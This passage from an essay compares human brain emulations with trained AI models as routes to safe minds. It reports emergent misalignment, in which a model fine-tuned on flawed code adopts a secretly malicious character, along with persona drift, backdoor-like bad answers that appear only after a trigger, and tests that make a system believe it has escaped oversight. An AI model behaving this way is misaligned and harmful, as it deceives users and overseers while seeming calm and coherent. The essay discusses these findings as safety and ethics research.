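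Despite these results, Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic who worked on the study of persona drift, is cautious about how soon researchers will be able to read and repair AI models at will. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. He reports more progress in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. He says Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

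### Is a misaligned model mentally ill?

Emergent misalignment looks rather like a mental disorder. A narrow cause changes the model's whole personality, as a drug that acts on one kind of receptor can change a person's. The model keeps its abilities, but its aims change. Persona drift resembles the slow changes that could affect an emulation, and a short test would miss both.

The comparison with AI suggests how to test an emulation. The model trained on flawed code shows why AI developers shouldn't judge a model's character from its performance at the task they trained it for, just as psychiatrists don't judge a patient's mental state from her arithmetic. Drawing on the AI experiments, the teacher's laboratory could expose her emulation to grief, flattery and questions about its own existence, and look for changes that an ordinary day would not bring out.

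But the two effects have different causes. Ketamine makes volunteers hallucinate by blocking a receptor, whatever the doctor's reason for giving it. In the code experiment, the effect depended almost entirely on the reason for the flawed code. The model seems to have learned what kind of character would secretly write such code, and then acted like that character in other situations.

The comparison with psychosis also misleads people about how a failing AI would behave. Psychosis often disorganises a person's thinking, while 99 per cent of the answers from Turner and colleagues' models were coherent. People who expect a dangerous AI to seem deranged may trust one that is calm and articulate. A misaligned answer is also no evidence that the model is in distress, whereas a faithful copy of a terrified human brain probably would be in distress.

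Finally, a disorder is usually a departure from a healthier state. The teacher's emulation can be compared with the teacher. A language model has no such original, because it learned from text by millions of people, and the helpful assistant is a role that its developers chose. They can tell when a model has left that role, but this doesn't establish that it has a disorder.

### The same points side by side

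| | Early emulation | Trained AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Where motives come from | The original's brain, altered by copying errors and guesses | Human writing, then training towards conduct the developers want |
| Knowledge of the internals | Long medical experience of brains, but no human emulation to study | Many experiments on running models, but no complete account |
| How failure shows | Distress, complaints or odd behaviour, though some patients notice nothing | Bad answers, sometimes only after a trigger |
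| Reversing a failure | Restoring a saved state, which erases what the copy has lived through | Retraining, or going back to an earlier version |
| Who is harmed first | The emulation | Users and other people |
| Moral status | Likely if the copying roughly worked | Disputed |

The clearest advantage of emulations is that their motives come from a human, but copying errors reduce this advantage. A new AI model has no inborn kindness for an error to damage, but people have had years to learn how training shapes the behaviour of AI models. The first human emulation would have no track record. On present evidence, researchers are better at changing an AI model's behaviour than they would be at changing an emulation's, even though they know far more about what a normal human wants than about what an AI model wants.

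Either emulations or poorly understood AI could be the safer technology, depending on how visibly each fails. At the Carboncopies workshop, Sandberg said the worst kind of AI would work reasonably well until a turning point, then become dangerous when it was too late to stop it. He would rather the danger appeared early, while the system is still manageable. The model with the hidden marker is a small example of what he feared. A terrified emulation would probably fail early and obviously, which is terrible for the emulation but safer for everyone else. An emulation whose attachments gradually changed would be closer to Sandberg's worst case.

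Emulations and AI systems can both fit their test data well and still be flawed. A participant in the discussion of the 2040 plan worried that a team would get stuck in endless "parameter-fiddling", adjusting a model until it matched the data so well that nobody noticed it was wrong. AI developers run much the same risk when they train away every bad answer their tests reveal. But a laboratory has an extra reason to avoid this with an emulation, because the emulation may be someone who experiences the adjustments.

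Changes to either an emulation or a language model are easy to reverse in a laboratory and hard to reverse once outsiders have the file. If the teacher's staff restore last month's version of her, she loses a month of her life, whereas developers who do this with a language model lose a month of work.

Early emulations would probably cause less widespread harm than AI models. A very large number of people use AI models, and a fault in one appears in every conversation at once. A fault in the first emulation would affect one copy, or a handful, unless somebody deployed it widely. This advantage exists because early emulation would be slow and expensive, and it would disappear as the hardware improved.

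### Would copying brains speed up AI?

Emulation research could also increase the danger from AI by helping people build it. Salamon says emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that all three would also speed up brain-inspired AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying a person. Eth (2017) reports Bostrom's view that this is the least safe kind of AI, partly because it would be messier than AI designed from scratch. It might have much of a brain's complexity without the human motives that make emulation attractive.

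Participants in a two-day workshop in 2011 estimated an 85 per cent chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation. They gave humanity roughly a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first. Their best guess, by a narrow margin, was that nobody should accelerate emulation technology. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, quotes the deciding reason, that work on emulation would bring superintelligent machines sooner. The report notes many shortcomings in how these opinions were collected.

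One commenter in that discussion doubted that brain-inspired AI would come first. He argued that simulated neurons are only components, and that building a mind from them might be about as hard as building ordinary AI from transistors. Another replied that neurons, unlike transistors, have already been shaped by evolution to produce intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to put them together.

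Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Branwen in an online comment that everyone at workshops after the same summit had wished uploads could come first. He worried that the easier steps towards uploads seemed likely to produce brain-inspired AI with neither accurate human emotions nor a human childhood. He didn't think accurate uploads themselves were untrustworthy.

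In a 2026 essay, Benson-Tilsen develops this into a case against emulation research in general. He thinks a complete emulation would be very helpful, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite harmful. Each advance would yield a partial emulation that AI companies could use, even if it were only an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron. Secrecy might prevent this in theory, but he doubts that any project could keep so many discoveries secret for so long. He makes a possible exception for mapping the brain's connections without trying to work out how it learns.

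Koene and Sandberg reached a more hopeful conclusion at the 2019 workshop. As Wiley explains it, AI researchers would benefit from knowing how the brain learns and reasons, but emulation may need only an accurate account of how individual neurons work, so a laboratory could copy the brain's methods without discovering what they are.

Their reply is plausible, but it seems to put the teacher's safety in conflict with everyone else's. It works best if her builders copy her brain without understanding it, which is also when her emulation is most likely to go wrong in ways nobody can diagnose. If they first learn how neurons store memories and what keeps a mood steady, they can make her copy safer, but what they learn could also help someone build a more powerful AI.

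This conflict was more serious in 2011 than it is now, because AI has advanced so much without emulation. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The leading models are artificial neural networks, which draw on early ideas about the brain, but nobody built them from a connectome. Whether the 85 per cent forecast has come true depends on how broadly "inspired" is defined.

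Emulation research has less to add to AI than it once did. Benson-Tilsen accepts that if somebody else had already discovered the brain's most dangerous methods, an emulation project couldn't make things much worse. But the main benefit has shrunk too. Salamon and Shulman hoped that emulations would arrive first and then build advanced AI carefully. No mouse connectome is finished yet, so emulations are now far more likely to arrive after very powerful AI. That AI might help make them, or it might make a lead irrelevant.

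### Making a mind safe by mistreating it

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that aligning a system, so that its goals match what people want, could easily do it serious wrong if it has moral status. Their argument covers both emulations and advanced successors of today's language models.

They illustrate it with Emma, an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds around 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her settings start as averages across their brains. This could go badly, since the average of Marder's 164 model neurons behaved like none of them. At first Emma's processing is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of adjustment by trial and error, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, in which she plausibly has emotions and fragments of conscious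 thought. Coherent thinking takes another million years or so.

OpenMind then aligns her. It makes her believe she has escaped, to see whether she will turn on humanity. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It attaches fear and anxiety to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them, and tests her loyalty by putting her through betrayal and bereavement. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two years in the outside world.

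Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment: creating Emma for this purpose, destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, limiting her abilities and denying her any political voice. There may be others that humans can't recognise. Because an unusual process shaped Emma's mind, she might be vulnerable to "alien harms", kinds of suffering that no human could undergo or imagine.

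OpenMind could say that it was protecting humanity. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the copies it destroyed were too confused to threaten anybody, and that the company can hardly plead self-defence against a danger it chose to create. OpenMind could also offer Emma great pleasure afterwards as compensation. They answer that companies under commercial pressure probably wouldn't bother, and that a later kindness doesn't generally cancel an earlier wrong. Pleasure for the final Emma also couldn't compensate the earlier copies, who no longer exist.

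Bradley and Saad made Emma's story deliberately extreme and don't offer it as a prediction. A company could avoid some of the ten wrongs fairly easily, for instance by paying its emulations or letting them vote. Deception is harder to avoid, because to find out how a system behaves when it thinks nobody can stop it, testers have to make it think so. They already do this to language models, and it may harm nobody. Doing it to the teacher would give her good reason to distrust everything around her, and could cause the paranoia that the staff were testing for.

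Repairing an emulation raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's researchers retrained a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples, and hardly anyone would call that brainwashing. If laboratory staff corrected a faulty dopamine setting that had made the emulated teacher gamble, most people would call it treatment. If they used the same controls to stop her resenting the laboratory, it would be brainwashing, even if both changes altered the same receptors by the same amount. The staff might not always know which they were doing, because an early emulation's anger could be a symptom, a fair response to how they had treated her, or both.

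Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until they have resolved these problems. They think people can consider the question more fairly for emulations than for advanced AI models, because useful emulations are not imminent and nobody yet profits from ignoring their interests. The teacher also has an advantage over a language model, which has no earlier self to consult. Before her scan, she can write down which changes to her mind she would accept as treatment and which she would refuse.
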